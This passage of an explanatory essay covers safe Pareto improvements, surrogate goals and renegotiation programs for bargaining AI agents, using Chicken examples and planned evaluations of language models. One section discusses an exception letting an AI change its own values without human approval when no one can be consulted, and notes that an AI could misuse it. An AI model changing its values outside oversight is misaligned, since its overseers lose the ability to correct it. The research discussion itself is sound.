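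They then identify outcomes that a player can safely add to its set. In Chicken, Row can respond to a crash by accepting every outcome in which Column gets exactly 1 and Row gets at least 1. Column, likewise, can accept every outcome in which Row gets exactly 1 and Column gets at least 1. Both sets then include the outcome in which each player gets 1, whatever else they contain. Row gives Column no reward for being stubborn, because Column could have got 1 by yielding to an insistent Row.

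In general, each player gets at least as much as it would in the efficient outcome that is worst for it. An outcome is efficient if no player could do better without another doing worse. This minimum is roughly what a player would get by conceding everything. For some beliefs, the players can't count on more than this, and they may fail to agree on anything better.

The guarantee also requires a player to be certain that, when it adds these outcomes to its set, the other side will add only outcomes of the same kind, if any. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, therefore describe the strategies as only "plausibly" in each player's interest.

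The softened crash shows why these beliefs matter so much. If a crash in Chicken leads to a fallback worth 1, insisting is never worse than yielding, and it is better if the other driver yields. If both drivers therefore always insist, they get 1 each, less than the 1.5 they expected when there was no fallback and each insisted half the time. If they had kept insisting half the time, the fallback would have raised their expected payoff to 1.75.

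### Who sets the demands, and when?

A renegotiation program keeps its initial demand, but a player who expects renegotiation might choose a higher one to start with. Similarly, people insured against an accident may take less care. DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that could reassure the other side.

Participation independence requires a player to make the same demand it would make if the other side didn't take part in renegotiation. Foreknowledge independence requires a player to make the same demand it would make if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part. Suppose that in Chicken, Row's program insists whether or not Column's program renegotiates. Row satisfies participation independence, but it violates foreknowledge independence if it chose to insist only because it expected Column to renegotiate. If Column's program instead insists and doesn't renegotiate,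 they crash, although Row might have yielded if it had known this in advance.

In the model of DiGiovanni and colleagues, players submit their programs independently, so the first condition holds automatically. This condition and the beliefs described above are enough to make players willing to take part. It is an open question whether players should also insist on the second condition. One argument for doing so is that an agent that satisfies the second condition can't make matters worse by preparing to renegotiate, even if everyone else refuses.

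The order of self-modifications matters for surrogate goals because of the second condition. Suppose the two drivers will have padded cars and will also adopt a preference that makes them treat a padded crash as seriously as a real one. If they adopt the preference before deciding how often to insist, they face the original game, so they insist half the time and get 1.7 each. If they fix their demands first, they value a padded crash at 0.8 when they choose, so they insist 83% of the time and get 1.17 each. Adopting the preference afterwards changes nothing, because their demands are already binding.

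Alice faces the same choice with her successor. If she gives it the surrogate goal and lets it decide when to refuse, it will make that decision as an agent that would hate to see the coin melted. If she sets the refusal rule herself, knowing that the coin will replace the warehouse as the target of threats, she has nothing at stake and can tell the successor always to refuse. Bob would then have no reason to threaten the coin, so he has to check who set the successor's demands as well as what it wants.

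Oesterheld, whom DiGiovanni quotes, extends this to decisions that don't look like bargaining. Someone who plans to hand their affairs to an AI with surrogate goals in 20 years might take risks until then that they would otherwise avoid, including in how they train the AI. By the time the AI adopts its surrogate goal, its position may already reflect demands that nobody whom the threats could really hurt would have made.

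This gives agents a reason to adopt surrogate goals early and postpone committing to particular demands. An agent can adopt a surrogate goal before it knows much about its opponents, because doing so doesn't commit it to any view of what is fair. Committing to a demand at that stage is much riskier. In the commitment race, agents would make both changes early, and an agent in a hurry might fix its demand first.

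The order in which players commit may matter for renegotiation programs too. The proofs assume that players commit without seeing each other's commitments. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the main argument seems to hold without this assumption, but he says this result needs more careful checking.

In Chicken, for example, when Row leads by committing to insist, Column yields only because a crash would be worse. If Row has also promised a fallback worth 1 to each, Column gets 1 whether it yields or insists, so it has no reason to yield. A leader would therefore prefer to offer the fallback only to a follower that would have insisted without it. To do that, Row must be able to verify what Column's program would have done in circumstances that never arose. DiGiovanni and colleagues also note that a first mover's decision about renegotiating could reveal private information. For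 example, an agent might refuse to take part in order to look aggressive, a problem the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among the obstacles to these schemes.

### How an early rule could exclude the remedy

An agent can lose the option of a safe Pareto improvement without rejecting it. If it commits to demanding 80% "no matter what", nobody can later add a renegotiation procedure. Developers could also remove the option by accident. DiGiovanni imagines a company that forbids its AI to change its own values without human approval, to keep the AI's goals from drifting. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal.

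He suggests an exception for surrogate goals that applies only when the AI can't consult anyone, and he expects it to add very little risk. That seems optimistic unless someone can define a surrogate goal precisely enough for the AI to recognise one, since an AI with other reasons for changing its values could claim the same exception. An agent that changes only its policy towards threats might not break the ban, but other agents may find it harder to verify how it will respond to every threat than to verify that it has a new goal.

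Agents have stronger reasons to leave such options open than to adopt them now. An exception lets them choose later, when they may know more about which order of commitments works. But a surrogate goal adopted after the first serious threats, or after the agents have fixed their demands, may come too late to help.

### What if the other side bargains harder anyway?

A player might refuse to renegotiate and demand more from players who are willing to, treating their willingness as weakness. DiGiovanni replies that a program can offer its fallback only to opponents that don't behave this way. An opponent that bargained harder because of the offer would lose the fallback, so it would have no reason to bargain harder.

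This reply works if players base their demands on the details of each other's programs. But a conditional offer would not deter players who check only whether a program renegotiates at all, perhaps because they fear that looking more closely would make them exploitable. Lukas Finnveden pointed out a separate flaw in the published algorithm, which offers a fallback to any program of the right general type, even one that the offer has made more aggressive. DiGiovanni thinks that adding a condition would fix this flaw, but he hasn't yet confirmed this formally.

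### Why not choose a different policy altogether?

Oesterheld has described a gap in the justification for his own proposal. In the border dispute, the new instructions are better for both countries than the default ones, but a country might prefer still other instructions, such as telling its representative always to insist, now that two insistent sides only scuffle. Similarly, the table for Alice and Bob only compares one policy with and without a surrogate goal. If Bob kept threatening the coin regardless, Alice would do even better with a successor that never paid.

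One reply avoids singling out any default. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that a player can add renegotiation to *any* program it might prefer, including one that always insists, and expect to do no worse. This answers the objection if the beliefs they assume are reasonable. Oesterheld's own suggestion is to split the decision in two, so that the agent adopts the surrogate goal first and chooses its other commitments only afterwards. Alice then can't compare the surrogate goal with a policy of never paying, because the agent that decides whether to pay already cares about the coin. This raises the question of order again, and it doesn't explain why Alice would agree to split the decision that way.

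### Choosing among improvements

Players may also disagree about which improvement to make. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example in a game of Chicken with harsher crashes. Column can also concede, which gives Row 8 and Column 0 whatever Row does. Column never does, because yielding is always better. The first pair of numbers in each cell gives the original payoffs, and the second gives what the players could arrange instead.

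| | Column: yield | Column: insist |
|---|---|---|
| Row: yield | 3, 3 → 4, 4 | 1, 5 → 3, 5 |
| Row: insist | 5, 1 → 5, 3 | −9, −9 → −2, −2 |

To arrange this, each player privately writes "insist" or "yield". They reveal their choices together and then do what a binding agreement prescribes for that combination. If Row writes "insist" and Column writes "yield", for example, Column concedes in the real game and Row gives Column 3 of the 8. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This halves every difference between outcomes, so each player's reasons for insisting and yielding keep the same relative strength. Unlike the representatives in the border dispute, these players don't have to pretend that a clash is worse than it is.

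Other improvements are also possible. Conceding makes a total of 8 available, and no original outcome gives the players a total of more than 6. They could therefore keep the original payoffs and add 2 for Row in every case, or 2 for Column, or 1 for each. Each option preserves the structure of the game and leaves neither player worse off, but Row and Column would still have to bargain over how to split the extra 2.

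The guaranteed minimum from DiGiovanni and colleagues limits how much the players can lose in this second dispute but doesn't settle the dispute. The players also need a common rule for choosing from overlapping sets. Agreeing on one is a milder problem, like choosing a programming language, because a player who dislikes the rule can adjust its set to get the same result.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how much players could disagree over which improvement to choose by generating 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting players pay each other made improvements much more common, but it also made choosing among them harder, since a payment can move gains from one player to the other. Changing the representatives' preferences, as Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed, tended to leave less to bargain over. Games with random payoffs may not resemble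 real disputes, so the experiment is better evidence of how the methods compare than of how often agents could use them.

Sometimes payments between the players aren't enough. In the usual game of Chicken, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, every outcome except the crash gives the drivers a total of 4, the most they can get. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the drivers first sell an outsider a contract that pays 4 if both of them choose "insist" on paper. The drivers again write down their choices, but commit to both yielding on the road. If both have written "insist", they give the whole 4 to the contract holder. Otherwise, they pay each other whatever is needed to match the outcome on paper. A buyer who expects a crash on paper 25% of the time will pay up to 1 for the contract, and each driver gets half. The drivers face the same incentives as before, but nobody crashes, and their average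 payoff rises from 1.5 to 2.

The order of commitments matters here too. The sale must come before the drivers make any other commitments, because a driver could raise the price by first committing to insist. The drivers must also choose before they learn the price, since they could infer from it how the buyer expects them to behave.

### Would AI systems use these methods?

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably adopt safe Pareto improvements without special help. He still thinks the subject is worth working on, because early systems or the people supervising them could rule the improvements out by mistake, and general progress in AI may not produce careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining.

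His agenda includes tests for such mistakes in current language models. Some would check whether a model recommends an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives, even when the user asks for one. Others would check whether a model that has read about safe Pareto improvements can recognise one and understands which questions about them are still open. The tests would begin with conversations and move on to negotiations in which models delegate to other agents. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out how to run them and what should count as a clear failure.

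His evidence in the agenda is informal. He and his colleagues found the models they used helpful with some tasks but mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even when given a lot of background material. Newer models may do better. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents three benchmarks for the broader skill of arguing well about questions that experiments can't easily settle. A high score on them wouldn't establish that a model would choose its commitments in the right order under pressure from a rival. DiGiovanni's planned negotiations would come closer to testing that.
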